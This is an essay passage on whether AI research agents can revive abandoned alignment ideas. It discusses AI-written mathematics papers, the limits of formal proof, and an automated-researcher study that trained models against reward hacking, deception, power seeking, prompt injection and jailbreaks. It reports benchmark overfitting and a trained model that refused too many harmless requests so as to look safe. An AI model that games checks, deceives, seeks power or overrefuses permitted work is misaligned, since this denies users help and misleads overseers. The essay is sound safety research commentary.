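Agents have a stronger record in mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten research problems, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find all ten cost about $2,000, or $200 each. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them. Someone revisiting an abandoned agenda would want agents to apply newer ideas to old problems, but without citations it is hard to see what has changed since people gave up.

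A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant, in 372 groups. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

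The rest are harder to trust. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in research-level mathematics is hard to establish without expert review. Within two days of the October release, the company withdrew three papers because of a sign error. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found it. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

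Even so, the release is a good reason to revisit proof-based agendas. It includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an open problem in computational complexity, the field that debate's theoretical guarantees draw on. If the model can solve problems like that, it could plausibly look for a faster algorithm that meets the logical induction criterion, or a debate protocol that needs weaker assumptions. This is an extrapolation, because the news coverage doesn't mention any alignment problem among the results.

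We also don't know how often the model succeeds on a problem that someone else chooses. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't a success rate, because OpenAI left out results it thought minor and one group can cover several problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. That list would help anyone revisiting old theory judge what a failed attempt means. At present, an agent's failure to prove a conjecture is poor evidence that the conjecture is false.

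A correct proof can also have little use if nobody understands it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. To use a result about an alignment method, people have to understand it well enough to know when its assumptions hold.

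### Why a proof can't choose its definitions

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that mathematicians still have to assess those assumptions and the significance of the result.

The formal statement may differ from the intended one. Suppose an agent translates logical induction into Lean and accidentally defines "trader" so strictly that no trader exists. Lean would then accept a proof that no trader can make unlimited profits, but the statement would be true of every market, including one with absurd prices. Experts make subtler mistakes of this kind, such as the faulty definition of stability in the first prover-estimator debate paper.

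A definition can also capture what it was meant to capture and still not meet a practical need. The logical induction criterion describes behaviour in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm that meets the criterion will still meet it after someone changes its probabilities on any finite number of days. An algorithm could therefore give nonsensical answers for its first million days and still satisfy the definition. That is acceptable in a theory of ideal reasoning, but an engineer who wants reliable answers this year needs a different guarantee. CIRL has a comparable gap, because proofs about a robot whose assumptions include the person's true reward don't apply to one whose assumptions leave it out.

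Formal proof still saves experts a great deal of work, because they can read a page of definitions instead of checking a hundred pages of argument. Agents can also help experts check the definitions by looking for strange objects that satisfy them. For example, an agent might find that a definition allows an algorithm that outputs nonsense for a million days, which experts can easily recognise as a problem once it has been pointed out.

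AI agents can't yet test ELK (eliciting latent knowledge) by proving theorems, because researchers have no agreed formal definition of what a model knows. Someone would first have to propose a definition, and experts would then have to argue about whether it was the right one.

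## Do AI agents inherit the field's blind spots?

An AI agent can inherit alignment researchers' blind spots in the ideas it chooses to revisit, the metric it optimizes and the way it interprets results. Popular methods dominate the text that models learn from, so an agent may overlook a neglected one. People mostly build benchmarks for problems they already care about, so an agent may have no way to measure progress on a neglected problem. Researchers also rarely publish their failures, so an agent has few examples to learn from and may misjudge what a failed test means.

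If these causes are strong, the cost model overestimated the chance that wrongly abandoned ideas would be revived. It used the same values for every idea, both for the chance that a person or agent chooses it (a) and for the chance that an agent recognises that it works (ra). Both chances could be lowest for the ideas that people wrongly overlooked.

### What agents choose when left alone

The earlier finding that human ideas did not improve agents' results comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can measure. For each one, four "librarian" agents searched the web and wrote a shared survey of existing methods. Five research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

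In each round, an agent read the survey and the scores so far, proposed a way to train a small open model, and wrote up the proposal before seeing any result. Another model checked the code, mainly to stop agents from training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. Training took about 30 minutes on one GPU. For each benchmark, the evaluator then calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

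(score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only one benchmark. The method also had to avoid significant losses in general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, though this check could miss a drop of about 11 points.

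The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues report how much of the gap the best one closed for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
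| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

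For all ten failures, the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. It used only about 2,400 training examples, but it was optimising for the same audit.

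Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and a published paper on one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

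Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not see a result and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. The difference in price is more certain. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $128 plus GPU time, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

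### Why the agents agreed with one another

For each failure, the agents mostly tried variations of one method. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that J. Wei and colleagues had published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Chen and colleagues call each case a "method monoculture" and attribute it to the dominant literature.

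A popular method may be popular because it works, so convergence alone doesn't show that the agents made a mistake. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they started with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and switched to preference optimisation when it scored better. But agents can only switch to a method that at least one of them has tried.

The librarians' survey probably influenced what the agents tried. It covered standard safety training, the best-known papers on each failure, the causes of the failure and recent related work. An old, rarely cited paper could easily be missing from all of these. But the survey seemed useful in a test on sycophancy, where agents without web access closed 29.4% of the gap with the survey and 20.7% without it. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than the gap between these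 figures, so the benefit is uncertain. If it is real, funders will be reluctant to remove the survey even if it narrows the search.

The compute budget also favoured methods that train quickly. Agents rarely proposed reinforcement learning, because each method had only one GPU for half an hour. For the same reason, they would rarely propose a dormant idea that needs long training, whatever they had read about it.

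Other fields show a similar narrowing. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used AI agents to generate 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. They gave each agent five related papers and asked for a new idea, and most of the agents could search for more papers. To compare ideas, they converted each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine distance between vectors, which is zero when two point in the same direction.

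| Average distance | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| From the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |

The AI ideas were more concentrated than human papers in 11 of the 12 fields, all but mathematics. They also stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work citing them did. Mixing models added only a little variety, since ideas from different models were just 0.570 apart on average. Four of the five models were small by current standards, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the most concentrated ideas.

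Only 10.5% of the AI ideas addressed a question that wasn't in the starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. This could help a dormant agenda if agents start from its own papers, because they will probably stay on its question and look for new ways to answer it. They are unlikely to return to that question if they start from this year's papers.

Language models also propose combining existing work more often than human researchers do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) reconstructed the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science, gave that work to nine language models, and compared the models' ideas with those in the papers. Connecting separate lines of work was the aim of 12.1% of the human ideas and 47–64% of the models' ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5.1%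 of the human ideas and 22–39% of the models' ideas.

Human authors were more likely than models to replace one faulty part or separate two things that others had mixed together. Debate recovered through changes like these, such as hiding the text from judges. An agent that combined the original design with a fashionable technique might have kept the fault. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan turned on the reasoning mode of one small model, it moved further from the human pattern, and the share of its ideas that aimed to connect separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. Giving models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also moved them further from that pattern.

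### Problems without a benchmark

An agent may think of a neglected idea and still have no benchmark score to improve. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because researchers had studied them widely. Their agents could not work on failures that had no benchmark. Chen and colleagues note that some failures lack one because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify it.

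Even sensible rules for choosing benchmarks can exclude the problem that a dormant agenda was meant to address. The team rejected any benchmark on which the untrained model scored below 0.05, because such a low score might reflect a lack of ability rather than bad behavior. But several old agendas are about systems that hide what they know or resist correction, and small models may be unable to do either well enough for a benchmark to detect it.

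When a benchmark does exist, agents may improve the score without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark, and it closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model 11.9% worse on the other. Eight agents given a single jailbreak benchmark generalised no better, and neither did two similar teams on different benchmarks. If a dormant idea's only test is the one in its original paper, an agent could appear to revive the idea when it has only learned to pass that test.

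Someone also has to anticipate what else might go wrong. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best model that passed the check on refusals scored 21.6. The team had added this check in advance because safety researchers know that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe. A neglected problem may have equally easy tricks that nobody has studied enough to block.

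A borrowed metric can also fail to measure what an idea was meant to do. For example, the score in the weak-to-strong study measured how much CCS helped to predict people's preferences, not whether it could detect a lie.

### Reading a result through the field's opinion

Even if an agent runs a suitable test, its conclusion should depend partly on how plausible the idea was beforehand, and the agent is likely to take that estimate from the literature. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 40% of working ideas and 10% of the others pass its tests. If an idea began with a 20% chance of working, a pass raises that to 50%. If the agent began with a more dismissive estimate of 2%, a pass raises it only to about 8%, and the agent may write off the result as a fluke.

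That conclusion is right if the field has good evidence for its pessimism, but if the only evidence is one experiment with a weak model, the agent lets an old false negative outweigh a new result. Unpublished failures make this worse, because an agent can't tell whether ten teams tried an idea and gave up or nobody tried it.

We have no direct measurement of how often agents make this mistake. Researchers have instead tested whether models can judge proposals before anyone runs them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. That is about 55 of the 92 pairs, only nine more than expected from guessing.

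A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More effort might change both scores.

A perfect score would not be reassuring for dormant ideas either, because it would mean that the model always preferred what experienced researchers prefer, even when they are wrong. *TastyBench* has the same problem, because it asks models to predict how quickly a paper will gather citations. Frontier models did badly, but even an agent that predicted citations perfectly would be a poor choice for finding good work that nobody cites.

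Judging whether a method is sound is closer to what revisiting an abandoned idea requires. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that model judges rate unsound ideas as sound. This suggests that agents may be too generous as well as too dismissive. An overly generous agent would keep the good ideas but also accept many bad ones, making the good ones hard to find.

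### Does it help to tell agents where to start?

One possible remedy is for people to choose the ideas. Chen and colleagues tried this in 30 runs, each starting from one researcher's idea. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, but they could switch to something else if it clearly worked better. They did about as well as agents in 30 runs without a human idea.

To test what affects the variety of methods, the team gave five agents working on jailbreaks either five different human ideas, one shared idea or none, and ran each arrangement seven times. It measured variety by Shannon entropy, as in the weak-to-strong study, but used eight families of methods, which made the maximum 3 bits, and calculated the entropy over each group of eleven consecutive proposals. Agents given five ideas began at 1.9 bits and agents given one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared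 within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three arrangements were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of every eleven proposals come from the same family.

The apparent benefit of assigned directions in the weak-to-strong study may not be real, since that study had only one team in each condition, while the August comparison used 30 runs of each kind.

If the benefit was real, the strength of the published methods may explain it. Existing weak-to-strong methods had closed only 0.23 of the gap, so an agent had good reason to try something else. Published methods for jailbreaks were much stronger, and a team lost little by settling early on the popular family. The instructions also differed. The weak-to-strong agents received vague directions and chose their own methods, while the August agents received a complete proposal and had to spend their first attempts reproducing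 it. Every August team had also read the librarians' survey, so even those without a human starting idea knew about a lot of human work.

The second half of the jailbreak runs is the most worrying for someone revisiting a dormant idea. The agents could see one another's scores and were free to drop the ideas they had been given, and they converged within about 20 methods. A fair test would have to keep an agent on the old idea for a set number of attempts and compare each attempt with the previous one, instead of with the best popular method.

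Assigning topics to agents has a more lasting effect when there is no shared score. Zhong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents write proposals about automated research. When the agents chose their own topics, they covered 36 kinds of task. Giving them a map of the area that showed which topics were crowded raised this only to 39, but assigning each agent a topic raised it to 125. Human papers in the area covered 200. Showing agents which topics are neglected doesn't necessarily lead them to work on those topics, so someone may have to assign them.

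A filter can also force agents away from familiar ideas. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues let agents train a model only if a language-model judge with web access rated the method surprising enough. With the filter, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy, and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. On the benchmarks, the filtered run beat the ordinary one for sycophancy and matched it for power seeking.

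The results were less consistent in an audit where another model tried to provoke the bad behaviour. The novel method for power seeking was far safer than the ordinary one, so the agents' usual choices had missed something better. But the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely safer than no training. A novelty filter also wouldn't necessarily favour old ideas. The judge searched for earlier work and marked methods down for resembling it, so a faithful revival of a published method might not pass the filter.

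### Can volume make up for poor taste?

One forum contributor has argued that agents may not need good taste, because nearly all research combines or improves existing ideas and agents can search far more of the literature than people can. Where experiments are quick and the score is a decent guide, an agent can try many mediocre ideas and keep the few that work. The August study supports this for problems with good benchmarks, since the agents' advantage over the researchers came partly from making about 150 attempts.

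But more attempts help much less when they resemble one another. Chen and colleagues tested this on sycophancy by restricting agents to supervised fine-tuning while letting them build any training data. That run proposed more methods than any other in the comparison, yet its best method closed only 4.5% of the gap. When agents could also use a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to match its own outputs, the best result rose to 18.7%. With no restrictions, it was 26.4%. Each was a single run, but the differences are large. If agents follow the field's habits and try only the wrong family of methods, even hundreds of experiments may not find one that works well.

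Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of volume more directly. They gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers people published in 2026. As a human baseline, they measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents' proposals reached 18% of that baseline on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. Making a group of proposals up to 17 times larger raised the match only slightly before it levelled off.

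In this comparison, agents score well when they propose what researchers went on to publish, but researchers don't publish much about ideas they have abandoned. A proposal that matches no published work could therefore show that the agent has escaped one of the field's blind spots.

Zhong and colleagues checked this by asking 11 reviewers to rate 192 documents without knowing who or what had written them. Proposals that matched no human paper scored 47 out of 100 for expected success, those that did scored 54, and human papers without a matching proposal scored 72. So the unusual AI ideas looked weak, not just unfashionable. However, the reviewers may share the field's prejudices, and nobody ran the experiments. The reviewers were most doubtful about whether the ideas would work, which cheap testing could settle.

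### Would people choose better?

A field relies on its own researchers to keep ideas from being abandoned, and they may share its blind spots. In the August study, the ideas from 28 researchers were no more original than the agents'. Language-model judges gave the human ideas average novelty scores of 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, slightly below the agents' winning methods in the ordinary runs. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared the same core, which was to train a model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

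Those researchers were not keepers of dormant agendas. The study recruited people who had published on a well-known failure, and let them choose the failure they felt most confident about. Three of the ten failures received no ideas. Someone who has spent five years on an agenda that everyone else left has shown that they disagree with the majority. Keepers have their own biases and may overrate an idea they have spent so long on, but their mistakes are less likely to coincide with the agents'.

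Human research is also diverse because many people do it. The 11,683 human ideas that Chen, Zhao and Cohan studied came from thousands of papers by different teams, while each set of AI ideas came from one model. A single researcher's ideas might have been just as repetitive. Funding a different person to maintain each of ten agendas therefore protects variety, which running one model on all ten might not do, even if none of those people has better judgement than the model.

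Keepers could lose some of this independence by asking the same AI system what to try next. In a pilot reported in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku suggested a research direction to each of 24 researchers, based on their biographies and paper titles. Two pairs of researchers received near-duplicate suggestions, all four about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. The overlap is modest, but these researchers came from three different areas, and people working on neighbouring alignment agendas have more similar biographies.

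### Testing every old idea

If agents can't be trusted to choose which ideas to test, perhaps they should test them all. One run for each of the roughly 4,000 papers in the AI safety database described earlier would cost about $49,000 at RECLAIM's average price, or $20 million at the cost model's assumed $5,000 per test. Testing every paper would raise *a*, the chance that a surviving idea gets a test, from 0.5 to 1. With the other figures unchanged, the field would recover 24% of its working ideas instead of 12%.

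The sweep would still miss ideas that the database leaves out, which are likely to be the ones the field has cited least. The database could include ideas that have no benchmark, but an agent would have no good way to test them.

Selection would also return once the agents had reported their results. At the rates in the earlier example of 200 ideas, the agents would report 460 successes, 380 of them false, and human tests of all 460 would cost $69 million. Nobody is likely to pay that, so someone would have to pick the most promising successes to test, and could easily favour the ones that already sounded plausible.

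A smaller sweep could control for this by ranking ideas partly on how much they differ from those already chosen. Xu and colleagues use such a rule to recommend research directions. Each candidate receives a score for how well it suits the researcher, minus a penalty that grows with its similarity to the closest direction already selected. Compared with taking each researcher's top choice, this reduced the average similarity between nearest neighbours from 0.663 to 0.608 and kept 99.9% of the suitability score. A language model judged suitability, so the actual loss may be larger, but the result suggests that there are often several good options and that choosing more varied ones reduces suitability only slightly.

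Choosing some ideas at random would reveal more about the agents' blind spots. If people check the results and find that randomly chosen ideas succeed nearly as often as the agents' favourites, the agents' taste is adding little. The sample would have to be large because agents miss many ideas that work. If they recognise only 40% of them, 100 random tests with no successes would still be compatible with about 7% of the untested ideas working.

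## Could the ideas be lost before the tools can revive them?

An agent can revisit an abandoned idea only if enough of it survives. The 60% chance of that in the cost model was a guess, and the parts of an idea disappear at different rates. A written description can last for decades after its code has stopped running and its authors have forgotten the details.

### Dead links and dead code

The best figures on lost code come from software engineering, where researchers have counted dead links in published papers. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) found that 4.8% of the artifacts from 2022 papers were unavailable, compared with 29.8% of those from 2017. If papers from both years were alike at publication, about 6% of the surviving artifacts disappear each year. An earlier count cited in the paper, covering 2014 to 2018, gives almost the same rate.

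Losses depended heavily on where researchers stored their files. Links were dead for 32.6% of artifacts on temporary drives and 11.8% of those on personal homepages, compared with 6.4% on GitHub and 7.1% on services such as Zenodo, which is designed for long-term storage. A homepage can vanish when its domain expires or its owner changes jobs, while a GitHub repository usually disappears only if its owner deletes or hides it.

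GitHub could also close, as Gitorious, Google Code and CodePlex did. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, holds all the repositories from Gitorious. *Referencing Source Code Artifacts* (2020) points out that people can therefore recover code behind old articles even if the researchers did nothing to save it. But the archive's coverage is incomplete. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) cites a study in which 93.98% of the GitHub links in academic papers still worked, but Software Heritage held only 68.39% of them. A web archive had at least one copy of 81.43%.

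Surviving code can also become unusable when something it depends on disappears. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) found that only 4 of 342 repositories linked to papers had disappeared, but predicted more failures from missing dependencies as projects came to rely on one another. An agent can often fix a missing dependency. If the code is gone, the agent has to work from the paper, and agents did much worse at that in the reproduction benchmarks.

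### How OpenAI's early RLHF experiments were nearly lost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the most widely used ideas in alignment. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well with the second. OpenAI published the code for its 2019 RLHF experiments, but four years later the experiments were already hard to repeat.

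Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF work. Part of OpenAI's training data was corrupted or missing, so the team substituted similar public datasets without knowing whether this would change the results. The original code ran only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte Nvidia V100 GPUs. Smaller machines ran out of memory, and newer GPUs were incompatible with the old version of the TensorFlow software library that OpenAI had used. Only Amazon rented out a suitable machine, at $31.21 an hour. A training run for the summarisation task took almost four days and cost about $3,000.

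The team rebuilt the code in PyTorch, a library that has largely replaced TensorFlow in research, and the results didn't match at first. Both libraries offer an algorithm called Adam, which sets the size of each training step. Adam divides each step by √v + ε, where v tracks the size of recent gradients and ε is a small constant. In TensorFlow ε stays fixed. PyTorch's version behaves as if the constant were

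ε·√(1 − β₂ᵗ),

where t is the number of steps so far and β₂ is a setting just below 1. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, the constant starts about 32 times smaller, so the early steps are larger. When the team compared the two after a short period of training, PyTorch's Adam had made one token 1.8 times as likely as before, while the largest increase in the original was 1.2 times. Larger models suffered more.

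Someone who rebuilt the experiment from the paper could easily choose PyTorch's Adam, copy the published value of ε and never see an error message. Hugging Face found the difference by comparing the outputs of the old and new code, which was possible only because the old code still ran. Published text can also be wrong. A 2020 paper by OpenAI researchers omitted a square root from a formula that their code implemented correctly.

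The team reproduced only part of the original work. Their new code closely matched OpenAI's learning curves on two writing-style tasks, but they did not try to fully reproduce the summarisation work because training was slow and brittle. In the run they tried, the model did not become what OpenAI had called a "smart copier", which summarises a text by copying sentences from it. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation and listed more than 20 details that mattered. Many people had a reason to recover the RLHF work, but if a dormant agenda had the same problems, there might be nobody to notice that its data was gone.

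### Models that companies withdraw

Many recent alignment experiments use models that only their developer can run. Anthropic acknowledges in *Model deprecations* that when a developer retires such a model, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models.

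This loss can be reversed if the company keeps the weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make past models available again. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the promise and said it went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. The promise doesn't guarantee that researchers will get access, or that the weights will outlast the company.

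No agent could rebuild a deleted commercial model from a description of it. A newer model may give an old idea a fairer test, but without the original model an agent can't check its code by first reproducing the published result. Research on how behaviour changed between model generations would permanently lose part of its evidence.

### Rebuilding an idea from its description

Written descriptions seem to last better than code. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes the project mentioned earlier, in which Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at their code. He succeeded with 162, counting a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. A paper's age made no detectable difference (p = 0.964). If age had no effect, a relationship at least as strong as the one he saw would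 arise by chance about 96% of the time.

That result is encouraging for someone who wants to leave ideas dormant, but Raff chose papers that interested him, many of them for a machine-learning library he was writing. A sizeable minority described well-known algorithms that other people had already reproduced and explained in lecture notes. Forgotten papers lack this kind of help, which old papers that people still want to use have usually had, so age might harm forgotten papers more than Raff's data show.

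Authors' help seemed to matter far more than a paper's age. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 for which at least one author replied, but only one of the other 24. He often wrote because a description was unclear, so these papers may have been harder to reproduce than average. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. Even if these explanations account for much of the difference, a researcher who still remembers the work could help an agent more than a better model would.

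Clear writing helped too. Raff reproduced every paper that he needed to read only once. The papers that took him six or more readings were several pages shorter than the rest, perhaps because their authors had cut details to meet a page limit. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off. Most agents stop within hours, so they would have reported that paper as a failure.

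### What laser builders couldn't learn from papers

Raff's correspondents could tell him things their papers left out. Sociologists have studied this kind of tacit knowledge since the 1970s, and the classic case study is about building a laser.

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at much higher pressure than earlier ones. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Laboratories learned how by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that had succeeded, or by hiring someone who had worked at one.

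Some of this was deliberate. One member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contains enough for anyone else to repeat the work. But the successful builders didn't always know what mattered. Collins later told Physics Today that the wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, but those with only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire stopped the laser from working.

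Laser builders also worried about details that made no difference. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. A British team filed theirs roughly to shape and an American team used pieces of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them, because copying the documents wouldn't be enough. An American experiment suggests that newcomers can still get as far as a design from documents. According to Nautilus, Livermore Radiation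 Laboratory asked three physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they did. But they didn't have to build the weapon, which is where practical skills would matter most.

Newcomers who try to build a laser or a bomb know that such devices can work, so if theirs fails, they can assume they have missed something and keep trying. Nobody has that assurance about an alignment idea that people abandoned before it ever worked, so an agent that fails to revive one can't tell whether it lacks tacit knowledge or the idea is bad.

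### Software can be copied exactly

The comparison with lasers is too pessimistic in one important way, because a copy of a program includes every detail of the original, even the ones nobody knew were important. OpenAI's 2019 code contained the right version of Adam whether or not anyone there had realised that it mattered. The British group that told Collins they had built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser couldn't explain why it didn't work, and gave up.

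An exact copy of the code therefore preserves much of the kind of knowledge that laser builders had to pass on in person. But the copy has to include the library versions, settings and data, since the same code can behave differently with other software. It also can't preserve what was never in the code. A debate experiment, for example, depends on how the researchers trained their judges and decided that a judge was good enough. Old code may also contain a pointless precaution, like the finely machined electrodes, that an agent will copy at great expense.

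Agents can recover some tacit knowledge without asking anyone. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system to do this, using Collins's classification of tacit knowledge. It searches the code of the papers a paper cites for details its authors took for granted. It learns other details by running its own code and seeing what goes wrong, much as a practitioner would. It also compares many similar projects to find habits the whole community shares. On 40 recent papers, its code's performance differed from the official code's by 10.04% on average.

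This is good evidence that missing details are often recoverable, but it can't show how many are not. Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge as the decisions that an agent can make with all of those other sources but not from the paper alone, so their definition excludes anything lost for good. Their system would also have less to work with on a dormant agenda, which may have few related papers with working code. The system debugs its work partly by comparing it with the paper's published results, and an idea that people dropped before it worked has no successful result to compare with.

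Trying every plausible version is another way to make up for missing details. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents retrace 13 astronomy papers from Nature and found that 11 left at least one necessary choice open. They then looked more closely at another paper, which reported that a population of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way spread over about 2.7 kiloparsecs. Three choices were open, and the agents ran all twelve possible combinations. The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one combination matched the paper.

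The agents had all the information they needed. The matching version included a small correction to the measured distances, and the paper stated its value. The agents had read this but did not realise that it should affect the later calculation until they saw the twelve results. An experienced astronomer might have made the connection at once.

Running every combination is affordable when only a few choices are open. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 combinations, which would cost about $12,500 at RECLAIM's average price per run. But a few of those versions would probably look successful by chance. Wang and colleagues could compare their results with a published figure. Without one, someone would have to decide which result to believe.

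### Failures that nobody wrote down

Many failed experiments are never made public, so an agent can't tell how many people have already tried an idea. This is less serious now that testing is cheap. In the cost model, people recognise a working idea 80% of the time and agents 40%. Suppose both also approve one in ten ideas that don't work. If an idea starts with a 20% chance of working, one failure by a human team lowers that to about 5%. Four failures by agents have about the same effect if their errors are independent, but it would take more if agents tend to make the same mistake. Replacing the lost evidence with four agent tests would cost $20,000 at the cost model's price of $5,000 per test, or about $50 at RECLAIM's prices.

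Researchers' reasons for stopping are harder to replace. An agent can read an abandoned agenda and suggest a dozen plausible objections, but it can't determine which one persuaded the researchers. The idea is worth revisiting if they left because funding ended, but if they found a fatal problem and told only their colleagues, the agent may spend months rediscovering it.

When a team breaks up, its private documents are the records most likely to be lost, because outsiders have no copies. A limited search found no documented case of alignment research disappearing this way, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since outsiders can't list documents they never saw. Published work is much safer. For example, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, but the team had already published its weak-to-strong experiments, so Anthropic's agents could later build on them.

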